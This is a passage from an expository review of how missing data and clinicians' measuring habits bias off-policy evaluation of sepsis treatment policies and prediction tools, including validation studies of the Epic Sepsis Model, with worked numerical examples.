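In another invented example, 100 similar patients receive fluids. The SOFA score falls by 2 points in 70 of them and rises by 1 point in the other 30, so the average improvement is 1.10 points. Doctors discharge half of the 70 before anyone records the new score. The average improvement among the remaining 65 patients is only 0.62 points.

If the doctors had instead based discharges on what was charted before the treatment, the patients who left would have been the same mixture as those who stayed. The average would still have been 1.10, but from fewer patients.

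Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole sequence of treatments. In their model, *η*ₜ is 1 while a patient is still under observation and 0 afterwards, and a patient who leaves does not return. The chance of leaving after treatment *A*ₜ is

*λ*ₜ₊₁ = P(*η*ₜ₊₁ = 0 | *S*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *R*ₜ₊₁, *S*ₜ₊₁, *η*ₜ = 1)

Whether a patient leaves can depend on the next reward and the next state, which the record lacks for patients who left. Here, missing at random (MAR) means that, given the patient's history so far, leaving is unrelated to that next reward and state.

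The team used a close relative of FQE that finds *Q* by solving an equation. For each step, they define the difference between what happened and what *Q* predicted:

*e*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + *γV*(*S*ₜ₊₁) − *Q*(*S*ₜ, *A*ₜ)

*V* is the average of *Q* over the policy's choices. With the correct *Q*, these errors average zero among all patients in the same state who received the same treatment. An analyst who ignores the missing steps looks for the *Q* that satisfies

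average of *η*ₜ₊₁ · *ξ*ₜ · *e*ₜ = 0

where *ξ*ₜ is a set of functions of the state and treatment. Under MAR, the errors average zero among the patients who stayed as well as among all patients, so the correct *Q* still solves the equation. No model of discharge is necessary. Under MNAR, patients who did better than predicted are more likely to leave. The errors of those who remain average less than zero, and *Q* comes out too low. Each underestimate then becomes part of the target for the step before.

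The correction is inverse probability weighting:

average of [*η*ₜ₊₁ / (1 − *λ*ₜ₊₁)] · *ξ*ₜ · *e*ₜ = 0

In the fluids example, improving patients had a 50% chance of staying, so each one who stayed counts twice and the average returns to 1.10. FQE can use the same weights when it fits its model. Wang and colleagues estimate *λ* with a shadow variable. They choose the discharge model that makes the weighted patients who stayed match the whole group on that variable. The method also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of staying, and it does not correct for doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment.

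### Wang and colleagues' simulation

To test the correction, the team simulated patients with two measurements and two possible treatments, and made patients with higher rewards more likely to leave. They created 250 datasets for each setting and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each. The results for ten-step stays were:

| Patients | Patients' departures | Method | Bias | Intervals containing the true value |
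| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | MAR | Uncorrected | −0.028 | 97.2% |
| 500 | MNAR | Uncorrected | −0.598 | 90.4% |
| 500 | MNAR | Weighted | 0.015 | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | MAR | Uncorrected | −0.029 | 94.4% |
| 1,000 | MNAR | Uncorrected | −0.614 | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | MNAR | Weighted | 0.003 | 93.2% |

Doubling the number of patients left the bias almost unchanged but narrowed the intervals, so more of them missed the true value. A hospital that pooled more records of this kind would become more confident in a wrong estimate. When the reward influenced leaving half as strongly, the uncorrected bias was also roughly half as large, at −0.246 for 500 patients and −0.307 for 1,000.

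Wang and colleagues built a valid shadow variable into every simulation, so the results confirm that the weighted method's correction works when its assumptions hold. It is harder to establish that those assumptions hold in a hospital.

### Early discharge in sepsis records

The team then applied the method to MIMIC-III sepsis patients, dividing the first 48 hours after onset into four-hour steps. About 72% of the patients lacked a complete record of this period because they had left intensive care or died. Wang and colleagues use patients who died, whose SOFA scores were higher, to introduce the problem, but their analysis excludes deaths within the 48 hours and considers only early discharge. They evaluated a policy that imitated the clinicians and three learned policies, which chose between no treatment, fluids alone and vasopressors.

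| Policy | Uncorrected value | Weighted value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 2.356 | 2.377 |
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | 4.459 | 4.542 |
| Duelling DQN | 4.823 | 4.925 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | 5.002 | 5.115 |

All four estimates rose, as expected if patients who left early were doing well. But the largest increase was 0.113, for an estimate with a standard error of about 0.6. The recorded state may already have explained most discharges, in which case the data were close to MAR and needed little correction. Or the previous Glasgow Coma Scale score may not have been a valid shadow variable. The small change is consistent with either explanation.

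The rewards also had a gap that the weighting did not address. Each reward depended partly on the change in lactate, and Wang and colleagues carried the last lactate value forward when nobody had measured a new one. By their formula, if a patient's SOFA score stays at 4 while lactate falls from 3.8 to 1.8 mmol/L, the reward for that step is about 14.6. If nobody orders the second test, the reward is 5. The reward looks complete in the dataset, and modelling discharge will not reveal the difference.

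### Why the ranking stayed the same

Wang and colleagues took 4,490 complete stays and deleted the ends of some of them by an artificial rule, so that they could compare the correction with a known answer. The rule made discharge more likely when breathing, heart rate and oxygen needs were near normal and when the next coma score was at least 14 out of 15.

| Policy | Complete stays | Ends deleted, uncorrected | Ends deleted, weighted |
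| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 1.075 | 0.504 | 0.988 |
| DQN | 2.160 | 1.437 | 2.227 |
| Duelling DQN | 2.368 | 1.672 | 2.450 |
| BCQ | 2.085 | 1.403 | 2.147 |

The correction removed most of the bias for every policy. But the known answers are also estimates, and the 95% interval for BCQ on the complete stays is wide, from 1.163 to 3.008. The test therefore shows only that weighting nearly recovers the estimates the same method would have produced without the deletions.

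The four policies rank in the same order in every column. Without the correction, every value was too low by 0.57 to 0.72, but a team that only wanted to pick the best policy would still have made the same choice. This is mildly reassuring when discharge depends on the patient's condition in the same way whatever the treatment, as it did under the artificial rule.

Missing outcomes can reverse the ranking of two treatments if the choice of treatment affects who can leave intensive care. Suppose another 100 patients like those in the fluids example receive a vasopressor. The SOFA score falls by 2 points in 65 of them and rises by 1 point in 35, for an average improvement of 0.95. None of them leaves, because the infusion needs close monitoring. Fluids are better (1.10 against 0.95), but the uncorrected figures favour the vasopressor (0.95 against 0.62) because they leave out patients who improved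 on fluids and left intensive care.

Wang and colleagues' results also show that restricting the data can change how the policies rank. BCQ had the highest estimated value in the full dataset but came third among patients who stayed the full 48 hours. The clinicians' estimated value fell from 2.356 to 1.075, presumably because patients who stay that long are sicker. The differences among the learned policies are well within the margin of error, so the change in ranking may be chance. It is still a reason not to discard every patient who left early, which some analysts do for convenience.

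### Missing rewards during a stay

A reward can also be missing while the patient remains under observation. For example, a missing bilirubin result makes it impossible to calculate a full SOFA score, even if the patient's blood pressure and heart rate are on the chart. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) use later measurements like these to make up for the missing rewards. Their shadow variable is the patient's next state, so the analyst does not have to find a separate one.

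They do not estimate the chance that a reward is missing. Instead, they learn a *bridge function* *b*, which converts the next state into a stand-in for the reward and must be right on average for each true reward:

E[*b*(*S*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *S*ₜ₊₁) | *R*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *A*ₜ] = *R*ₜ

In an invented example, 100 patients in the same state receive the same treatment. Sixty do well, with a reward of +1, and 40 do badly, with a reward of −1, so the true average is 0.20. The record contains the reward for 50 of those who did well and 10 of those who did badly, and the average of these is 0.67. Everyone's next blood pressure is on record. Among patients with a recorded reward, it is normal in 90% of those who did well and 40% of those who did badly. The bridge function must then satisfy

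0.9 · *b*(normal) + 0.1 · *b*(low) = 1

0.4 · *b*(normal) + 0.6 · *b*(low) = −1

The solution is 1.4 for normal pressure and −2.6 for low pressure. Neither value is a possible reward, but they give the correct averages. Of the 40 patients without a recorded reward, 21 have normal pressure and 19 have low pressure, so their stand-ins add up to −20. The recorded rewards add up to +40, so the average for all 100 patients is 0.20.

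Wei and colleagues use these stand-ins in FQE. They also add to the patient's state an indicator of whether the previous reward was recorded, which lets them evaluate a policy that reacts to an earlier gap, for instance by lowering the dose when the last outcome is unknown. They assume that the clinicians in the records did not react to such gaps, which is doubtful because doctors generally know which results they are still waiting for.

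### If the next state affects whether the reward is recorded

The bridge function is valid only if, among patients with the same state, treatment and reward, the next state is unrelated to whether the reward is recorded. Wei and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that recording depends on the patient's current condition and not on future events. But in intensive care, the next state may reflect events that affect whether the reward is recorded. If a patient's blood pressure drops during a four-hour step, the doctor may order the blood tests needed to calculate the SOFA score at the end of that step. The low pressure is then both part of the next state and the reason the reward is recorded.

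Suppose that, among the same 100 patients, staff record the reward for everyone whose next blood pressure is low and for half of those whose pressure is normal. The recorded rewards average 0.02, which is 0.18 too low. Among patients with a recorded reward, 82% of those who did well and 25% of those who did badly have normal pressure. The bridge function assigns normal pressure a value of 1.64. All 35 patients without a recorded reward have normal pressure, so the corrected average is 0.58. This is 0.38 too high, about twice the error from making no correction.

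In this version of the example, a simpler method gives the correct value of 0.20. It fills each missing reward with the average recorded reward for the same next blood pressure, which works because recording depends only on blood pressure. In the original version, the same method gives an incorrect value of 0.56, while the bridge function is exact. An analyst therefore has to know why staff recorded some outcomes and not others before choosing between the two methods, and the record seldom contains the reason.

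### Wei and colleagues' results

In simulations with up to 2,048 patients, the bridge method had the smallest errors whether 20%, 40% or 80% of the rewards were missing. Its advantage grew with the length of the stay. Filling in rewards by ordinary regression led to squared errors above 100 million after 32 steps, because each step's mistakes carried over into the next. When the reward was a simple linear function of the state, other methods came close to the bridge method with 80% of the rewards missing.

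For the test on real patients, Wei and colleagues used 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III who had at least ten four-hour steps. The reward at each step was the fall in SOFA score. No rewards were missing, so the team hid some, mostly low ones. The policy they evaluated lowered both fluids and vasopressors by one level whenever the previous reward was hidden.

| Method | 20% hidden | 40% hidden | 60% hidden | 80% hidden |
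| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FQE with all rewards | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.46 | 2.32 |
| Bridge function | 2.99 | 3.39 | 3.81 | 4.98 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 4.15 | 5.58 | 7.10 | 11.91 |
| Recorded rewards only | 4.54 | 5.81 | 7.33 | 11.76 |
| Rewards filled by regression | 6.22 | 9.55 | 13.17 | 20.02 |

The values are in points of SOFA improvement over 40 hours. The score has a maximum of 24, so the regression method's average improvement of 20 is not credible. The top row falls from left to right because the policy lowers doses more often when more rewards are hidden. The bridge function did best throughout, but with 80% of rewards hidden its estimate was more than twice the full-data value. Every method, corrected or not, overestimated the policy's value because most of the hidden rewards were bad.

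This test favoured the bridge function because the patient's state included the SOFA score, so subtracting the next score from the current one gives each hidden reward exactly. In a real record, a missing SOFA score would be missing from the next state too. The comparison with weighting is also less decisive than it appears, because Wei and colleagues had to adapt that method from one designed for patients who leave.

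The two corrections address different kinds of missing data. The bridge method needs a recorded next state, so it cannot be used for a patient who has left the unit. Wei and colleagues' analysis excluded all patients with fewer than ten steps. Neither method handles missing measurements in the state, which weighted Q-learning addresses.

### Estimators that disagree

Several recent studies report more than one estimate of the same policy's value, which gives a rough idea of how far the estimates can be trusted. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026) found that their learned policy outscored the clinicians on three measures.

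| Measure | Learned policy | Clinicians | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| FQE | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

The policy scores higher than the clinicians under both FQE and importance sampling, but this agreement is less reassuring because FQE's estimate of the clinicians' own value is twice as high as importance sampling's. That value should be easy to estimate, since the records show what happened to the clinicians' patients. Unless the two estimates are on different scales, at least one of them is wrong by an amount many times larger than the policy's advantage.

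Estimators can also disagree about whether a policy's value is positive or negative. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compared policies on 500 MIMIC-III patients held out from training. For random treatment and for one learned policy, the doubly robust estimate was negative and the FQE estimate was positive. Only one policy in the main comparison outscored the clinicians on both estimates. In that policy, a language model proposes treatments like those clinicians choose, and a learned value estimate selects among them. The policy's doubly robust advantage over the clinicians was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300.

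Two estimators that agree are better evidence than one, but the same fault in the records, such as a missing reward or an uncharted reason for treatment, can affect both. The effective sample size was also low for every policy that differed from the clinicians' behaviour. In the thesis *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, importance sampling and FQE estimates both varied substantially, and the learning methods' confidence intervals overlapped. Dividing records into coarse time steps can also inflate FQE estimates, as the diabetes simulations showed.

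### What a dataset has to preserve

Some questions about a policy have no answer in a given dataset, whichever estimator the analyst uses. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out exactly when this happens for a single treatment decision. They suppose that clinicians acted on a detailed history *h* and that the analyst receives only a summary of it, in which some different histories look the same. For each history and treatment, they calculate the weight from importance sampling:

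*w*(*h*, *a*) = *π*(*a* | *h*) / *μ*(*a* | *h*)

The summary determines the policy's value if and only if all histories that look the same have the same weights. Otherwise, two populations with different true values could produce identical data, however many patients there are.

The 1,000 patients with the same apparent lactate fail this test. Doctors who noticed mottled skin treated 75% of the sick patients and 6.25% of the well ones, so the weights for a policy of treating everyone are 1.33 for the sick and 16 for the well. The record doesn't distinguish the two groups. By Lee and colleagues' formula, merging such patients could leave the policy's survival rate uncertain by as much as 85 percentage points. If the doctors had tossed a coin, both weights would be 2 and the record would be sufficient, which is why the coin-tossing doctors' data gave the right answer despite the wrong lactate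 values.

An estimate of the difference in value between two policies can be exact even when the estimate of each policy's value is not. Suppose two policies both give a vasopressor to every patient without a lactate result and differ only in how they treat patients who have one. Missing information about the untested patients affects both values equally, so it cancels out of the difference. Researchers comparing policies are therefore better off estimating the difference directly than subtracting one uncertain value from another.

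More detail does not always help. Lee and colleagues examined data from HeartSteps, a study of phone prompts that encourage people to walk. A later version of the study used a rule based on whether someone had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When the team grouped the minute-by-minute counts into five-minute blocks, they could not tell whether a person was below the threshold at 6.4% to 6.9% of 6,590 time points. With half-hour blocks, the share rose to 33% to 51%, depending on where the blocks began. Adding back the total for the previous 40 minutes resolved every case.

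For a sepsis dataset, the equivalent would be to keep the facts that doctors used to choose a dose, such as the latest lactate result, when staff measured it and whether a repeat test was pending.

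## When measuring habits differ between hospitals, patients and years

A dataset reflects how one hospital measured its patients over one period, even if it keeps every fact the doctors used. Another hospital that adopts a policy learned from that dataset may order lactate tests more freely, or only for patients already in shock. A missing lactate result looks the same in both hospitals' records but may imply a very different risk.

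Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, give this problem a formal definition. Let *X* stand for the values a record could hold, *Y* for the patient's outcome and *R* for the pattern of which values are present. Missingness shift occurs between a source *s*, where the model learned, and a target *t*, where staff use it, if

Pₛ(*X*, *Y*) = Pₜ(*X*, *Y*), but Pₛ(*R* | *X*, *Y*) ≠ Pₜ(*R* | *X*, *Y*)

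The equality means that both places have the same kinds of patients, with the same outcomes, and differ only in how they measure them. Real hospitals usually differ in both their patients and their measuring habits, which makes it hard to tell how much of a model's failure comes from the measuring habits.

### The same rule in a hospital that tests less

In an invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 300 of them sick. A drug lowers the sick patients' mortality from 40% to 20% but raises the well patients' mortality from 1% to 3%. At the first hospital, which supplied the records, doctors test 270 of the sick patients and 130 of the well ones. At the second, they test 100 of each.

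| | First hospital | Second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untested patients | 600 | 800 |
| Sick patients among them | 30 (5%) | 200 (25%) |
| Mortality if no untested patient gets the drug | 2.95% | 10.75% |
| Mortality if every untested patient gets it | 3.85% | 7.25% |

A policy learned at the first hospital correctly withholds the drug from untested patients. At the second hospital, the same rule leads to 86 deaths among the untested, compared with 58 if they had all received the drug. Treatment is better when more than one in eleven untested patients is sick. A missingness indicator would not help, because it has the same value for untested patients at both hospitals.

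The rule fails because doctors chose whom to test by signs of illness that nobody charted. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best prediction stays the same when testing habits change, provided the record marks its gaps and the gaps are either unrelated to patient data or depend only on variables recorded for everyone. If doctors had chosen by blood pressure alone, tested and untested patients with the same blood pressure would be equally likely to be sick, however many tests the hospital did. The model would still need enough training examples of each pattern of gaps.

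### Gaps that look like negative answers

This proof does not apply to records that leave their gaps unmarked. Zhou and colleagues encountered this problem while working with a regional healthcare provider, whose records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public health data suggested that 75.7% to 90.3% of the region's adults had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium, without the provider learning of it. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in the patients' health. Drug tables in intensive-care databases also leave gaps unmarked.

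A model can fail completely when measuring habits change. Suppose one hospital stores nearly all its lactate results in a central laboratory field, another stores them in a bedside blood-gas field, and both enter zero in empty fields. A linear model trained at the first hospital will rely on the laboratory field, which is almost always zero at the second. Zhou and colleagues show that in a case like this, the model does no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone. It can do far worse than that when the two measurements are related but not identical.

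Their correction compares how often each field has an entry. If 60% of patients have one at the first hospital and 45% at the second, the analyst deletes a random quarter of the first hospital's entries for that field and retrains the model. The analyst does not need to know how many entries are truly missing at either hospital. Deletion does not work if the second hospital has fuller records, but for linear models the team also derived a formula that works in either case. In simulations with two duplicate measurements, the formula reduced the squared error from 1.26 times the variance of the outcome to 0.19 times. A model trained on data from the target setting reached 0.18.

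The corrections did not work on real intensive-care data. Zhou and colleagues predicted death within 48 hours at two eICU hospitals with 3,006 and 2,663 patients, and got these AUROCs:

| Linear model | Tested at hospital 1 | Tested at hospital 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained at the same hospital | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Trained at the other hospital, no correction | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Trained at the other hospital, formula | 0.540 | 0.556 |
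| Trained at the other hospital, deletion | 0.555 | 0.511 |

Both corrections assume that entries go missing regardless of the patient's condition and that the hospitals treat similar patients. Zhou and colleagues think the data probably violate both assumptions. For the same reason, the fall from 0.713 to 0.593 does not measure missingness shift alone.

### Changes within one hospital

Measuring habits can change even when a model stays in the same hospital. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) used weekends as a natural experiment, because doctors and laboratories may be less available then. They studied 31,692 MIMIC-III patients and 21 laboratory tests. Among patients who went on to do well, those admitted at weekends had fewer kinds of test in their first 24 hours than similar patients admitted on weekdays. A weekend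 test may therefore be a stronger sign that doctors were concerned than the same test on a weekday.

Researchers trained models on weekday patients and tested how well they predicted survival in weekend patients. For comparison, they trained the same models on weekend patients and used the same test patients as before. Models that ignored the measurement process predicted less well than those that used it, and their performance dropped more between weekdays and weekends. This contradicts the common view that ignoring measuring habits makes a model safer to use in a new setting. But the weekend is a mild test, since the hospital, its software and most of its routines stay the same.

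A new test panel can cause a larger change. If a hospital adds lactate to its routine morning blood tests, nearly every patient will have a result, and having one will no longer mean that a doctor was worried. A model that had learned to associate lactate tests with danger would then overestimate the risk for most patients in the unit.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) warns that researchers can also create a shift themselves when they add measurements to the development data that staff will not have when they use the model. The development records then have fewer gaps than the records at the bedside.

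### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a tool that draws on clinicians' suspicion. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The original version is a logistic regression that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. It gives warnings, not treatment recommendations, but its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors often start because they already suspect sepsis.

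*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics.

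Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how much of the accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. They studied 77,582 stays at the same medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

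| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians' first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, so on this evidence the model did not identify patients before their doctors suspected sepsis. When the team excluded only the predictions made after one type of order, the AUROC fell most for blood cultures (to 0.53) and least for fluids (to 0.61). Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

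A less damaging explanation for some of the fall is that records contain less information early in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. Roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's loss may therefore reflect the difficulty of early prediction, and the other 0.06 its reliance on what clinicians had ordered. This split is approximate because the models also differed in other ways. The team also used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off, so patients whose doctors acted early had less time to reach a high score.

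In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that several organisations had studied the same model with different clinical workflows and published on its positive effect on patients. A tool can help patients even if it adds little new information, for instance by prompting staff to act on a suspicion they already have. This benefit depends on how a hospital responds to alerts, so it may not carry over to another.

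The Epic sepsis model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations, although these studies also differed in which predictions they counted. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals in one network, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to recognise in patients who are already very ill, an explanation based on differences in patients rather than in how staff measured them.

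### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it.

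| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version's score drops by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the evaluation stops at the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. This is a large improvement on the original, which also scored lower at all four sites in the same study. For the cases the new version caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. Its predictions may still reflect some of the clinicians' suspicion through other entries, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*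 lists medication administration and procedures among the model's inputs.

The last row of the table shows that the model's usefulness still depends on measuring habits. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless the patient has a complete blood count, because those scores vary too much. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, so they had no reliable warning. Wong and colleagues excluded them, so the AUROCs apply only to the remaining patients. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw blood and run this test.

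The alert thresholds also do not transfer between hospitals. In Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases, so using Emory's threshold of 37 there would catch fewer. False alarms remain common. The sites had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

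### When the tool changes what staff measure

A tool that staff trust can itself cause missingness shift. Suppose the first of the two hospitals in the example adopts the policy. Doctors see that it advises withholding the drug from patients with no test result, feel reassured about those patients, and begin to test less. Once they skip 28 of the 270 sick patients they used to test, 58 of the 628 untested patients are sick, which is just over one in eleven. Withholding the drug from untested patients is now the wrong choice, even though testing of sick patients has fallen by only about a tenth and the hospital's total number of tests has fallen only from 400 to 372.

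An alarm can prompt clinicians to order more tests, which can make the tool that raised it look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and they acknowledge that alerts may have prompted some of these orders.

This could make even a useless tool look accurate. Suppose the tool raises alerts at random for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 10% of patients have sepsis whether or not there was an alert. Doctors order the cultures and antibiotics needed for sepsis to be recorded for 90% of the sepsis patients with an alert and 50% of those without. The record then shows sepsis in 9% of the patients with an alert and 5% of the others, so the random alerts seem to predict it. Retraining the model on these records would teach it to repeat its own alerts.

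Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch to the new version. All four sites had been using alerts from the original, so the switch probably changed behaviour less than a first introduction would have. The switch is therefore less likely to have caused a large distortion, but the earlier alerts could already have affected which patients doctors tested.

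### Patients whom staff measure less

Measuring habits can also differ between groups of patients in the same unit. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, the preprint of the MIMIC-III study of patients with arterial lines, compared groups after adjusting for illness severity and other patient characteristics. These are the average numbers of measurements in the first 24 hours:

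| | White | Black | Hispanic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure | 34.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |
| Heart rate | 31.1 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| Hematocrit | 2.75 | 2.49 | 2.48 |

Age made a larger difference for some measurements. Patients over 65 had 12.2 temperature readings, compared with 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30, but laboratory tests became less frequent with age. Men had about one more temperature reading than women. Measurement frequency showed no clear pattern by insurance, language, marital status or religion.

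The ethnic differences are statistically clear but mostly small. One or two fewer blood-pressure readings out of 34 would seldom change treatment, especially in patients whose arterial line measures pressure continuously. The gap of about 10% in hematocrit tests is more concerning, although other laboratory tests showed no consistent pattern. The study could also have missed inequality. It included only patients who had received an arterial line, so it cannot detect unequal decisions about who gets one. The severity score used for adjustment also depends on recorded measurements, so a patient with fewer tests may look less ill than they are.

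Undertesting does more damage when test results are used to label who is ill. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, identify it as a source of bias in the labels used to train clinical models. The bias arises when analysts label everyone without a positive test as healthy, including ill patients who were never tested.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, and 100 in each group have the same infection. Doctors test 80 of the infected patients in the first group and 50 in the second, and the test is always right. The records show infection rates of 8% and 5%, although both are really 10%. A policy that gives antibiotics when the estimated risk is above 6% would treat only the first group. The risk estimates would appear perfectly accurate for both groups when evaluated on the same records. If doctors then test the second group even less because its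 risk seems low, the next version of the model will underestimate that group's risk further.

A fairness check can miss a disparity if its definition of sepsis depends on the care patients received. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the second Epic model performed disproportionately badly for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group. But their definition left out patients with sepsis who never received a culture and antibiotics, so the check could not show whether one group had more such patients.

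Survival is a safer outcome for training a treatment policy because measuring it does not depend on who was tested. Undertesting can still affect which patients the policy learns from. The AI Clinician's developers, for example, included only patients who had received antibiotics and a culture. If doctors recognise sepsis later in one group, its milder cases may be left out of the data, and the policy will learn about that group mainly from its sickest patients.

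### Remedies and their limits

One possible remedy is to keep the pattern of missing values out of the model. *Prediction with Missing Data* describes this as a trade-off. The pattern adds information, as earlier comparisons of missingness indicators showed, but a change in measuring habits can distort that information enough to cancel the gain. Such a change does not affect a correct prediction made without the pattern.

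In the two-hospital example, a policy that ignored testing would assume that 30% of untested patients were sick, the rate in the whole hospital, and would treat them all. This would cause about 5 extra deaths among the 600 untested patients at the first hospital and prevent 28 among the 800 at the second. A cautious developer might accept that trade-off, but the analyst would need to know the 30% figure, which can't be determined from records with MNAR gaps. Deleting the indicator does not make a policy ignore testing, because a model trained on filled-in values still learns the old testing habits.

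Jeanselme and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their network learns to predict how long the patient will survive, and also when the next laboratory tests will happen and which tests they will be. They argue that these extra tasks make its internal summary of the patient less sensitive to changes in measurement. The supporting theorem applies only to extremely small changes, and they accept that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small. They also cite studies in which several established methods for adapting models failed to improve predictions of death across eICU hospitals or across years of MIMIC data.

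These approaches have had little testing under realistic shifts. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) states that its simulations differ from earlier work by letting the missingness mechanism change between a model's development and its use.

Retraining a model on local records, as Epic now allows, directly addresses differences between hospitals. It requires enough local patients with known outcomes, and the model still goes out of date when local habits change. All four sites in the 2026 study had tuned the model, so the results do not show how well it would work without tuning. Estimating a treatment policy's value from local records also requires enough patients whose doctors treated them as the policy would, and a single hospital may have too few.

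Shi and colleagues recommend including measurement frequency in models and auditing records for bias. In their data, the number and frequency of measurements alone predicted death within 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for the recorded values. Any model given these counts is therefore likely to use them, even where they reflect unequal care rather than illness.

Hospitals can also watch for changes in how often staff order each test. This would detect a new panel or a failed data connection, but not a change in which patients the doctors test. If the first hospital still tested 400 of its 1,000 patients but chose them less carefully, the number of sick patients among the 600 untested could rise from 30 to 150.

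Testing a random sample of the untested patients would reveal the difference. In a sample of 60, the hospital would expect to find about 3 sick patients under the old habits and 15 under the new ones. The extra blood tests cost money, and the hospital would have to repeat the check regularly because the policy's recommendations can change which patients doctors test.

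## Safeguards before a learned policy is used on patients

A hospital can learn what missing results indicate on average by testing a sample of its untested patients. A policy could do something similar for individual patients by recommending a test when a result it needs is missing. Most of the sepsis policies described so far cannot do this because they can only recommend doses. If a patient has no recent lactate result, the AI Clinician still selects one of its 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

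### When a test is worth its cost

In the example of the two hospitals, a drug added 20 percentage points of survival for sick patients and cost well patients 2 points. Suppose that a perfect test can tell the two apart, at a cost equivalent to 0.5 points of survival per patient for the blood loss, the delay and the staff time. If a share *p* of the untested patients are sick, the average gains over treating nobody are:

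treat everybody: 20*p* − 2(1 − *p*)

test everybody and treat the sick: 20*p* − 0.5

| Share who are sick | Treat nobody | Treat everybody | Test, then treat the sick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0 | −1.56 | −0.10 |
| 5% | 0 | −0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 0 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| 90% | 0 | 17.80 | 17.50 |

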